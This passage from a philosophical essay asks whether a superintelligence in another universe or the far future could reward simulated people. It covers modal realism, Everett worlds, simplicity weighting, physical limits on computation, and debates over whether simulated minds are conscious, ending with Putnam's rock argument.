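Gómez-Torrente replies that Friederich misapplies a test from cosmology. Cosmologists have theories on which a physical process produces many universes, and they do not know beforehand what share of the observers in them would be like us. It therefore makes sense for them to prefer a theory on which we are typical. In the case of all possible worlds, we have good reason to think beforehand that observers like us and observers unlike us are equally numerous, so we have no reason to expect to be typical.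 This seems a good answer to the claim that Friederich has refuted modal realism, but it does not show that a modal realist can be as sure as anyone else that the sun will rise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia offers a reason to think that a modal realist can still trust induction. Everyone already agrees that induction could fail, and it is hard to see why it should matter that it does fail for somebody in a distant world. The blog post *Shrugging off Sceptical Alternatives* similarly suggests that believing in deceived people in other worlds only commits us to accepting that the most reasonable theory might be false.

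That answer is much harder to accept for someone who hopes for a reward, because it works only if the mere existence of people in other worlds makes no difference to what we should expect here. She wants it to make a difference, since she thinks she might be one of the simulated people like her who exist in other worlds. She would then have to take equally seriously the possibility that she is one of the people like her whose reasoning fails, in which case she can't trust the reasoning that led her to believe in the superintelligence. If she decides instead that none of these people matter to what she should expect, modal realism gives her no more reason to expect a reward.

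### Whether good behaviour would make any difference

In 1974 Robert Adams asked what is wrong with doing evil if the same evil will occur in some other world anyway. Whether you save a drowning child or let her drown, a counterpart of yours does the opposite, so the total amount of good and evil in all the worlds seems to stay the same. In a selfish version of the argument, you need not pursue what you want because a counterpart will get it if you don't.

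Lewis answered the selfish version by saying that we want things for ourselves. Cresswell (2005) agrees in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, and gives the example of a person who hopes to win a lottery and is not comforted by knowing that someone else will win if she loses. Lewis answered the moral version by saying that we may care especially about people in our own world, and that a person who does evil causes it, whatever happens in other worlds.

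Mark Heller supported the moral objection with a more elaborate case. Roz can save a drowning child, Righty, while on a distant planet Lisa can save another, Lefty. A quantum link between the two women's brains ensures that exactly one will decide to help. Whatever Roz does, one child lives and one dies, so Heller doubts that she has a clear duty to save Righty. He thinks that if modal realism is true, we are all in her position.

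Cresswell replies that Heller has changed the subject, because Lefty is another actual child. In modal realism, he argues, "if I don't save her, my counterpart will" means only "if I don't save her, I could have", and I am to blame because I could have saved her. But he admits that Lewis may be unable to explain why disconnected universes are not just more parts of what is actual.

If, as Cresswell's defence requires, "a superintelligence in another world rewards someone just like you" means only that someone just like you could be rewarded, then it is probably true but gives you nothing to look forward to. If it means more, because the other worlds really are further places where people enjoy and suffer things, then Cresswell's reply fails and Adams's worry remains.

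This is a particular problem for Alexander's merged being. Lewis conceded that modal realism is a problem for utilitarians who want to maximise total happiness across all worlds, because no act changes that total. The merged being has a very similar aim. If it rewards a kind woman, a being just like it somewhere else decides not to, and the total stays the same. It would have more reason to act in a smaller multiverse, or in one where some universes count for more than others, so that an opposite choice elsewhere need not cancel its own.

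### Everett's many worlds and the mathematical multiverse

Some multiverse theories also do not depend on Lewis's argument. According to *The Multiverse*, philosophers tend to believe in other universes because these universes make sense of a difficult concept, while physicists tend to believe in them because they explain experimental findings.

Hugh Everett proposed an interpretation of quantum theory in 1957. The theory often describes a particle as having no definite position, and this indefiniteness can spread to large objects. In Erwin Schrödinger's example, the decay of a single atom determines whether a cat dies, and the theory describes the cat as neither definitely alive nor definitely dead. On Everett's proposal, as many physicists now understand it, the cat is alive in one world and dead in another, and both worlds are real. Quantum theory is extremely well confirmed, which gives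 this proposal a kind of support that Lewis's worlds lack. But other interpretations fit the same experiments, so this evidence does not favor Everett's worlds over those alternatives.

All of Everett's worlds obey the same laws, and the theory gives each a weight equal to what we would ordinarily call the chance of that outcome. If our civilisation has a 1% chance of building a superintelligence that rewards simulated people, then such superintelligences exist, but only in worlds with a total weight of 0.01. Everett's proposal therefore makes the existence condition nearly certain, but a person's prospects seem to be much the same as if there were one universe and a 1% chance.

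Everett's worlds also share a past until they separate, so whatever you do today is part of the history of every world that branches off from this one tomorrow. A superintelligence in one of those worlds is in the causal setting and might even find records of what you did. Only the worlds that had already separated from ours are beyond your causal influence.

The mathematical multiverse goes further than either of these. Philosophers usually say that a table is concrete and a number is abstract, but they draw this distinction in several conflicting ways. *The Multiverse* describes how this has led some people to conclude that tables are mathematical too. If all of reality is mathematical, every mathematical structure may seem as real as ours. Tegmark argues that a complete description of a world that does not depend on human beings would have to be purely mathematical. One can accept this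 and still deny that the world itself is mathematics, because a description can have properties that the thing it describes lacks.

Someone who accepts the mathematical multiverse cannot dismiss a merely possible superintelligence for being abstract, because on that view she is a mathematical structure too. She can still doubt, as Heinen does, that mathematics is enough for consciousness.

| | Main reason to believe in it | What it contains | How its universes are weighted |
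|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's worlds | They help to explain possibility, meaning and properties | Every way a universe could be | No natural weighting is known |
| Mathematical multiverse | Reality may be mathematical all the way down | Every mathematical structure | Possibly by simplicity |
| Everett's many worlds | They solve a problem in quantum theory | Every outcome that quantum laws allow | By quantum theory itself |

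### Weighting universes by simplicity

Alexander says that simpler universes exist "more". There is a mathematical way to make this idea more exact. Imagine writing a computer program that prints out the full history of a universe. If the program is n binary digits long, give it a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of producing exactly that program by tossing a fair coin n times. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, writes the total weight of an output x as

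m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the length of a program p, and the sum covers every program that prints x and then stops. Short programs contribute by far the most, so the weight of a universe is roughly 2 to the power of minus the length of its shortest description. A universe that needs 100 digits gets about 1,000 times the weight of one that needs 110.

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Leuenberger's formula assumes a particular universal machine, a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run, but there are infinitely many such machines. The choice of machine provably has a limited effect on length. If a program of 100 binary digits can translate one language into another, the shortest description of a universe in the second language is at most about 100 digits longer than in the first. But 100 digits can change a universe's weight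 by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

When this method is used for prediction, enough data will eventually outweigh a bad choice of language, but nobody has data from other universes. It is also easy to rig the language in favor of a particular universe. Someone could take an ordinary programming language, put a 1 in front of every program, and add one new program, the single digit 0, which prints the entire history of a universe with a kind superintelligence. The new language can describe everything the old one could, and it gives that universe a weight of at least 1/2. Someone else could do the same for a universe with a cruel superintelligence. Both languages are rigged, but the formula doesn't define what a fair language would be.

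It is also unclear what the weight measures. When used for prediction, it is a credence that a certain description is true of our universe. In the mathematical multiverse every universe exists, so the weight cannot be the probability that a universe exists. Alexander takes it to be an amount of existence, but it is hard to say what it would mean for one thing to exist twice as much as another. The weight is easier to understand as a credence about which universe you are in.

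Simplicity in this sense has to cover more than the laws of the universe. A very short program can print every finite string of digits, one after another. Its output contains your whole life somewhere, among a great deal of nonsense, but the instructions for finding it would be about as long as a direct description of your life. Leuenberger therefore follows the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in adding the length of the instructions for finding the observer to the length of the description of the universe. A superintelligence might live in a universe with very simple laws, but the instructions for finding one simulated human in one of its computers might still be very long. If the laws took 500 digits and the instructions another 400, the weight would be 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ rather than 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

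Lewis has no natural way to measure his worlds, and simplicity does not give him one either. It weights worlds by the programs that describe them, but there are only as many programs as there are whole numbers, and his worlds form a much larger infinity. Almost all of his worlds therefore have no program that describes them, and get no weight.

### What plenitude costs

If every possible rewarder exists, so does every possible punisher and every possible superintelligence that takes no interest in humans. According to Lewis's principle of recombination, what happens at one time never guarantees what happens next. Suppose a superintelligence is about to reward a simulated woman for her kindness. In another world, an exact duplicate of it up to this moment tortures her instead. In a third, a duplicate deletes her and resumes unrelated work. Even a superintelligence that has always been kind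 therefore has duplicates that turn cruel.

Gómez-Torrente argues that for most ordinary properties, the possible observers who have the property are as numerous as those who lack it. Being rewarded by a superintelligence seems to be such a property, and so does being punished by one. A modal realist can be certain that some superintelligences reward people like her, but counting the people rewarded and the people punished gives her no reason to expect a reward more than a punishment.

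Weighting by simplicity does not reliably break the tie, because the instruction "reward the kind" is about as long as "punish the kind". If one is three bits shorter, it gets eight times the weight, but a small change in the language used to write the instructions could reverse that advantage, so a difference this small is poor evidence about superintelligences.

We can infer more about superintelligences if the multiverse is smaller. If they arise only where physical laws allow, and mostly because living creatures build them, we can ask what those creatures would want and what they would probably make. Those questions don't help if every possible superintelligence exists, whether or not anyone had a reason to build it.

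## What a finite superintelligence could compute

A superintelligence, in our universe or another, can reward you only if it can simulate you. For a finite superintelligence, simulating humanlike minds in general mostly takes computing power. Simulating one particular human, with that person's memories and character, also takes information about the person, and no computer that physics seems to allow is powerful enough to do it without that information.

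### Running human-like minds

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the two best-known estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. One scales up from a small piece of nervous tissue in the retina, whose function engineers have already reproduced, and gives about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The other uses the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and how often they fire, and gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Supplying sights and sounds adds very little, because human senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second.

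Bostrom then estimates the cost of every human mind there has ever been:

100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds a year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

This comes to between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. (Bostrom prints 10³³ to 10³⁶, which is about fifteen times too low.) For the computer, he cites a rough estimate by Robert Bradbury that a machine with the mass of a large planet could carry out 10⁴² operations per second. At the higher cost, it would run the entire mental history of humankind in

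1.5 × 10³⁷ ÷ 10⁴² = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ seconds,

or 15 millionths of a second.

Nobody has ever simulated a human brain, so these figures could be badly wrong. But even if a brain needed a hundred million times as many operations as the higher estimate, the planet-sized computer would still finish in 25 minutes.

The simulated people also need surroundings. Bostrom thinks simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible without radically new physics, but that a simulator could take shortcuts. It could leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when someone looks through a microscope. It would need to simulate computers down to their logic elements, because people can check what computers do. If anyone noticed a mistake, it could edit that person's brain, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation.

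### How much computing physics allows

Bostrom's planet-sized computer uses only designs that engineers can already describe. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asks what no design could exceed. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 takes energy, and changing it faster takes more. A computer with energy E can therefore carry out at most

2E/πħ

operations per second, where ħ is a constant of quantum physics, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, its limit would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly. Memory has a limit too, set by how many different physical states the computer can be in. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre box, it is about 10³¹ bits.

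In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the same limits to all the matter in the visible universe and concludes that it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang.

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate a limit on future computation. They imagine a civilisation that sends out self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, most matter moves out of reach, and the radiation weakens on its way back. The civilisation can collect at most about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, no matter how long it waits. An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, and a computer at that temperature uses at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules to process one bit. Dividing the total energy by the energy per bit gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰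 bits for the whole future, which happens to be close to Lloyd's figure for the past.

A computer that lost almost no energy as heat might run forever on a limited supply of energy. Krauss and Starkman consider this possibility in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* and point out that a civilisation with a finite amount of information can perform only finitely many different computations. An everlasting reward from a finite superintelligence would therefore eventually repeat itself.

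The practical limit is probably much lower. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, gives his estimate that a civilisation spreading through space could perform at least 10⁸⁵ operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ human lives.

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human mind for 50 years | 1.5 × 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Every human mind so far | 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ |
| A planet-sized computer in one second | 10⁴² |
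| A civilisation that spreads through space | At least 10⁸⁵ |
| All the matter in the visible universe so far | At most 10¹²⁰ |

### Searching for one particular person

A superintelligence that knows nothing about you might try to find you by going through every possible person. Any description of a person can be written as a string of binary digits, and there are 2ⁿ strings of n digits. If a machine has 10¹²⁰ steps and spends only one on each string, the longest strings it can search completely have

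log₂(10¹²⁰) ≈ 398 digits.

A machine with 10⁸⁵ steps can manage 282 binary digits, and one with 10¹²⁰ steps can manage 398. At eight bits per character, 398 digits is about 50 characters of text, or one short sentence. Faster computers don't help much because every extra digit doubles the work, so the larger machine gains only 116 digits, or about 14 characters.

Nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe a person's brain. Lloyd's memory limit for a kilogram of matter suggests a ceiling around 10³¹. The true figure must be far above 398, since at Bostrom's rate the senses can take in that many bits in four millionths of a second. If a million bits, the length of a novella, were enough to distinguish you from everyone else who might have existed, there would be 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible people, a number with more than 300,000 digits, compared with 121 digits for 10¹²⁰.

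A superintelligence could narrow its search by skipping any string that doesn't describe a working human brain. The remaining strings would still include descriptions of everyone who could have existed but never did. Nothing in those brains would distinguish them from the brains of people who had lived, so the superintelligence could not tell from even a complete list of possible humans which one was you.

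If the machine already had the million bits, it could copy them in about a million steps, but it lacks information about you.

### Where the information could come from

A superintelligence in our future could try to reconstruct you from records such as letters, photographs and DNA. Each independent yes-or-no fact about you halves the number of people you could be, so a million-bit description takes a million such facts. Most people leave far less evidence than that about their inner lives. The superintelligence could fill some gaps by guessing, since people are alike in many ways, but the result would be partly you and partly a plausible invention. A detailed scan of your living brain would be much better evidence.

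The superintelligence's task is easier if you are already in one of its simulations. Your brain state is then in its memory, so it doesn't need to look for you. It may have set out only to run some human-like minds, and yours happened to be one of them. To reward you, it just has to keep the program running and change what happens next.

A superintelligence that cannot receive any signal from us has no records of you and doesn't know your brain state. It would have to work out from physics that you exist. It would need a description, possibly short, of our universe's laws and starting state, plus any further information needed to distinguish our history from the others those laws allow.

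The search limit is stricter here because the machine has to run each candidate universe to see what it contains. Lloyd's figures are also the minimum needed to simulate the visible universe on a quantum computer. A machine with 10¹²⁰ operations would therefore use them all to test one universe like ours in full detail.

It could do better by simulating only the human minds. At 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations per history, it could run about 7 × 10⁸² different human histories, enough to cover every combination of outcomes for 275 yes-or-no events, or 275 bits. But at each conception, one of roughly a hundred million sperm fertilises the egg, and specifying which one takes about 27 bits, so 275 bits are enough for only about ten conceptions. You, your parents and your grandparents account for seven. A machine with 10⁸⁵ operations could not cover every combination of outcomes for those seven.

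This is a serious problem for Alexander's merged being if the being is finite and has to find people in universes it can't observe, but it is much less serious for a being that only wants to make some humans happy.

### Chaos, quantum branching and coarse models

Heinen's objection to imperfect simulations rests on chaos, the growth of small errors. Chaos is a problem for a machine that has to estimate our universe's laws and starting state. If errors double at every step, each further step of accurate prediction requires one more binary digit of accuracy in the starting value of every quantity the machine tracks.

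If quantum events happen by chance, knowing the exact laws and starting state is not enough to compute our history, because each event with two equally likely outcomes adds a bit to its description. On Everett's many-worlds view, every outcome happens, so a simulator could run all the branches together without knowing which was ours. Lloyd notes that a quantum computer could do this efficiently, with about as many bits as the universe has. To reward one person in one branch, the simulator would still need the bits that identify her.

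The simulator might avoid having to single you out by using a general rule that applies to you, such as "whenever a kind person dies, continue her life". But it would still have to simulate our universe accurately enough for you to appear in it, and on Lloyd's figures a full simulation would take as many operations as the visible universe can have performed.

A coarser simulation would take far less computation. Leuenberger argues that even a very advanced civilisation could not reproduce every physical event in its own past, so any simulation of its ancestors would have to be an efficient approximation. Bostrom suggests one such approximation, in which details are filled in only as people observe them.

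*Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports an objection to this from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. She asks what algorithm could recognise conscious beings, work out what they were about to look at, and fill it in quickly without inconsistencies. She also points out that we can't usually ignore what happens on small scales and still get the large scales right. For example, climate models cannot represent anything smaller than tens of kilometres, but small-scale events still affect the weather. Climate scientists approximate these events and can check the approximations against observations.

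Bostrom's partial answer is that a simulator that can rewind doesn't have to get everything right the first time. Hossenfelder's example also shows that a coarse model can capture what is typical without capturing particular events. A good climate model can predict a typical July in Madrid, but not whether it will rain there on a given day in fifty years. Similarly, a coarse simulation of human history might produce convincing people, with wars and love affairs much like ours, but none of them would match anyone who ever lived. Such a simulation is good enough for running human-like minds, but if the goal is to run a particular human, every shortcut and every edit that hides a mistake could make the simulation depart from what really happened.

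### Simulating one's own universe

No computer could run a complete, real-time simulation of the universe that contains it, and some people reject the whole idea of simulated worlds for that reason. Suppose a computer has m bits of memory and the rest of its universe has b bits. The universe can be in 2^(m+b) states, while the memory can be in only 2^m. Some different states of the universe would therefore have to be represented by the same memory state, and the computer couldn't tell them apart.

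A computer also couldn't always calculate the future faster than it happens. If it could, you could program it to predict what its screen will show at noon and then show something else, so any prediction it made would be wrong.

Neither argument rules out simulating part of the universe, such as the people on one planet. A simulation that runs slower than real time also avoids the speed problem, because a computer that computes what happens at noon only after noon can no longer make the result false. The memory problem remains, so a computer can simulate in full detail only a region smaller than itself. These limits apply only to simulating one's own universe. A superintelligence in a larger universe could have enough memory to simulate ours.

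Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that we might be in a simulation run by ourselves, which seems to conflict with this. His proof assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis, roughly that a computer can calculate anything that physical processes do. It also uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain a full copy of its own text and calculate with it without an endless regress. Kleene's theorem shows that self-simulation involves no contradiction, but it is about idealised computers that never run out of memory. A computer with a fixed memory still faces the counting problem.

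Neukart and colleagues describe a chain of simulations in which the people in each one build the next. If each computer obeys the same laws as the universe it simulates but is smaller than that universe, the computing resources eventually run out and every simulation further down the chain stops. Only an outside programmer with more resources could prevent this. A simulated person might therefore lose a promised reward because a computer several levels up ran out of memory.

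In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza estimates the energy needed to simulate the entire visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth that still matches observations of high-energy neutrinos. He finds that the energy or power needed is either physically impossible or astronomically large, even in the least demanding case. He concludes that only a universe with very different physics could simulate ours.

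Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a blog post announcing the commentary, accepts that a universe like ours cannot simulate a similar one but says that Vazza does not address Bostrom's basic premise. This seems right, because Bostrom's simulator needn't follow neutrinos through the Earth if it can supply believable readings to the few detectors that look for them. Vazza's result still matters to anyone who imagines a future superintelligence replaying the real past in physical detail, because he shows that this kind of simulation would take too many resources.

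### The dispute over undecidability

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, make a stronger claim than Vazza's. They argue that it is logically impossible for our universe to be a simulation. Their argument has five main steps:

1. A computable theory of everything would have a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for drawing conclusions from them, and it would include arithmetic.
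2. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent theory of this kind leaves some truths unprovable.
3. Some of these truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. Something in nature that no algorithm can capture must therefore make these facts true.
5. A simulation only follows an algorithm, so it would leave this part of nature out.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, a short paper from a personal research project, Redden (2025) replies that Faizal and colleagues confuse what a theory can prove with what a computer can run. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, but a computer can still work out any pattern's next state by applying the rules. To show that nobody can simulate our universe, Faizal and colleagues would need evidence that getting from one moment to the next in nature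 requires solving an undecidable problem, and Redden says that nobody has found any.

Redden's reply is convincing. The black hole example doesn't help Faizal and colleagues either, because a simulator can enter a state as data and calculate what follows without proving what state a black hole is in. They also list general questions in physics that no algorithm can answer in every case, such as whether a quantum system has a gap between its lowest and next-lowest energies. But a simulator can calculate what one particular system does without answering the general question.

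If some physical processes were beyond any computer, a simulator could still leave them out or approximate them, unless human minds depended on them. Faizal and colleagues mention a theory on which they do. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff think the brain uses a quantum process that no algorithm can reproduce, and that this is how mathematicians recognise truths that no computer can prove. If that theory is correct, no ordinary computer could run a human mind, even if one could simulate the rest of the universe. The theory is highly disputed, and it is about brains much more than universes.

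### Tipler's Omega Point

Tipler's theory avoids the limits on a finite superintelligence by making the superintelligence infinite. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes the physicist David Deutsch's summary of the theory: the universe is finite in space and time, but its memory, its energy supply and the number of steps it can compute are all unlimited. This is not a contradiction. If the first step takes one second and every later step takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps take only

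1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 seconds.

A machine with infinitely many computing steps could simulate you without any information about you, because it could simulate every possible human.

But faster steps take more energy, so the energy available must grow without limit as the universe collapses. Radiation gains energy as the collapse compresses it, and Lloyd calculates that in a universe full of radiation, the energy is proportional to 1/√t, where t is the time left. This becomes infinite as t approaches zero, but it grows too slowly to allow an infinite number of operations. The number of operations depends on the area under the energy curve, and the area under 1/√t between t = 0 and t = 1 is only 2. For an infinite number of operations, the energy must grow at least as fast as 1/t, which has an infinite area under its curve. Lloyd thinks that the quantum effects of gravity make such growth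 unlikely.

Lloyd assumes that the universe collapses evenly, whereas Tipler relies on an uneven collapse, in which life draws power from the differences between directions. Lloyd's calculation about radiation therefore might not rule out Tipler's theory, but the theory would still work only if the energy kept growing at densities where no established theory of gravity applies.

The theory also requires the universe to collapse, and the universe's accelerating expansion is strong evidence that it won't. If the acceleration continues, Krauss and Starkman's limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits applies to everyone. Physicists don't know what drives the acceleration, so they can't rule out that it will one day stop and reverse. Even then, life would have to survive the collapse and steer it in the right way. Unless all this happens, a superintelligence in our future would be finite, and it could simulate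 a particular dead person only as accurately as the surviving records allowed.

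## Would the simulated person be conscious, and would it be you?

Even a perfectly accurate simulation can reward someone only if the simulated person has experiences. It gives you something to look forward to only if that person is you, or is someone whose fate should matter to you as your own does. These requirements are separate, because a computer might simulate a conscious stranger or a likeness of you that feels nothing.

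### Replacing neurons one at a time

Computational functionalism is the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever physical system runs it. Nobody can explain how a computer would produce experiences, but Chalmers (2014) points out in *Mind Uploading* that nobody can explain how a brain does either, and that we know of no difference between the two that would explain why only brains can.

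The best argument for functionalism goes further. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines that a surgeon replaces one of a patient's neurons with a silicon chip that receives the same signals and sends the same signals in response. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and continues until the whole brain is silicon. The brain keeps the same functional organisation throughout: it has the same number of parts, with the same possible states, depending on one another in the same way. The patient therefore says and does exactly what he would have with neurons.

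If the silicon brain has no experiences, consciousness must have disappeared during the replacement, either suddenly or gradually. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron ended all of the person's experience, and the surgeon could turn it on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.

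If consciousness faded gradually, there would be a halfway stage. Chalmers calls the patient at this stage Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a slight twinge. He reasons as well as anyone and is paying attention, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers finds this hard to believe too, so he concludes that the experiences would not fade at all.

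The philosopher John Searle described a different halfway stage, in which the patient knows what is happening and wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be having these horrified thoughts, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they would do in someone enjoying the game, and Searle does not believe that the chips are thinking.

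A reward also has to feel good, so it matters whether a silicon brain might have different experiences from the original. Suppose it would see blue where the original sees red. Somewhere in the series of replacements, changing no more than a tenth of the brain must then make a significant difference to the colour experienced. The surgeon could install a silicon copy of that tenth beside the original, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the colour the patient sees when he looks at an apple, but he would notice nothing, because his functional organisation would be the same in both positions. Chalmers finds this even less believable than the case of Joe. If he is right, a perfect simulation of a delighted person would also feel delight.

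Both arguments assume that a rational, attentive person cannot be badly wrong about his own experiences. All our evidence for this comes from people whose brains are made of neurons. Someone who doubts that silicon can be conscious may reply that we should expect the assumption to fail for a half-silicon brain. Chalmers claims only to have shown that rejecting functionalism has consequences that are harder to accept than people realise, not to have proved functionalism.

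His conclusion is also conditional. If something is organised like a conscious brain, it has the same experiences. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have that organisation. In that case, a superintelligence could not put anyone in a computer by reproducing the organisation of their brain.

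### Simulating a mind and producing one

Searle's best-known objection is that a simulation of something usually isn't the thing itself. A computer model of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a computer model of a mind to have thoughts. In his Chinese room example of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese perfectly, without understanding his answers. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, and that a brain has causal powers that a program lacks.

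Functionalists reply that some properties do survive simulation. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, but Chalmers observes that a simulated computer is a computer, and a comment on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds. These examples don't settle whether consciousness is more like wetness or addition. Functionalists need the neuron-replacement argument to show that it is more like addition.

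They can also apply that argument to the Chinese room. A tiny person replaces each neuron and does its job, and then these people take over one another's jobs, keeping written notes, until one person does everything. Chalmers argues that if consciousness survives every step, it is still there at the end. It belongs to the system of notes rather than to the person updating them, so it does not matter that this person understands nothing. Many people find it absurd that a system of notes could be conscious, but it would also seem absurd that a hundred billion cells could be conscious if we did not know that it happens.

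Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives a different reason to doubt that software can be conscious. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi), which depends on how the hardware is connected rather than on the program it runs. In an ordinary computer each transistor interacts with only a few others, so Φ stays very low even if the program simulates a human brain perfectly.

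The theory does not rule out silicon minds. If each neuron had its own chip and the chips were physically connected as the neurons had been, the silicon brain could have about as much Φ as the original. Chalmers's patient might therefore stay conscious until somebody transferred the work of the chips to an ordinary computer. A functionalist will answer that the patient would then be in the same position as Joe, since the transfer would not change the patient's behaviour. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised another objection by showing that a large but simple network of logic gates, which does nothing intelligent, could have more Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted this consequence, though many readers took it as a reason to reject the theory. If the theory is true, a superintelligence could still reward simulated people, but it would have to build hardware wired like their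 brains.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) defends a stricter, biological view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough for it. Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely to come from current methods but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. According to an introduction to an interview with him, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, one of his reasons is that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to simulate metabolism too.

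A functionalist can accept that last point and simulate the metabolism too. This would take more computation, but on Bostrom's figures a planet-sized computer has plenty to spare. If consciousness requires actually being alive, the extra detail will not help, but Seth would then need to explain what life contributes besides the processes a computer can reproduce. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, supports Seth's general approach but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, doubts that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of, given how many hybrids of evolved and engineered material are possible.

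Even if Seth is right, a superintelligence would still have some way to reward people. According to the blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, he is open to consciousness in AI systems that are "in some relevant sense alive". A superintelligence could perhaps build such systems, or grow human bodies. But it would then be making people, which takes much more than running a program.

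### Putnam's rock

Functionalism also requires a fact about which computations a physical object is running. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system, meaning any object that its surroundings can affect, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state follows which. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof in detail and then answers it.

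Consider a machine with three states, in which A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads back to A. To show that a rock implements this machine between 12:00 and 12:06, Putnam would reason as follows:

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings are always changing it slightly.
2. Divide the six minutes into six equal periods. Let s₁ be the set of all the total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. No two sets overlap.
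3. Define three broader physical states. The rock is in state a when it is in s₁ or s₄, in state b when it is in s₂ or s₅, and in state c when it is in s₃ or s₆.
4. Let a stand for A, b for B and c for C.

| Minute | Set of physical states | Broader state | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₁ | a | A |
| 2 | s₂ | b | B |
| 3 | s₃ | c | C |
| 4 | s₄ | a | A |
| 5 | s₅ | b | B |
| 6 | s₆ | c | C |

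The rock goes through the states in the right order, A, B, C, A, B, C. If we grouped the six sets differently, it would implement some other machine. With enough periods, it could match any sequence of states, including those of a computer that simulates you in paradise. If running the right computation is enough for consciousness, then the rock is conscious and has every kind of mind that a computer could have.

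Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that, under a suitable interpretation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. He concluded that whether something computes depends on how an observer chooses to describe it.

The computation seems to come entirely from the interpretation. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* illustrates this by replacing the rock with a list of whole numbers. If we match 1 to a machine's first step, 2 to its second, and so on, the list "implements" any machine just as the rock does. But the matching is only a record of the machine's steps, so somebody has to work them out first. Müller (2014) adds in *Pancomputationalism* that people who say everything computes must explain what would count as not computing, or their claim risks being meaningless.

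### What it takes to run a computation

These replies show that the rock is useless as a computer, but a mind might exist whether or not anyone could use it. Chalmers therefore looks for an objective difference between a rock and a computer. He objects that the rock only happened to go through the sequence. It implements the machine only if it would go from a to b however it came to be in a. If a lorry had driven past at 12:01, the rock might have gone into some other state. He doesn't object that "s₁ or s₄" is an unnatural state, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

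The rock must also have the transitions that the machine never uses. Suppose the machine has a fourth state, D, which leads to A. A machine that starts in A never enters D, so Putnam's method assigns no physical state to D, and nothing about the rock makes it true that D would lead to A.

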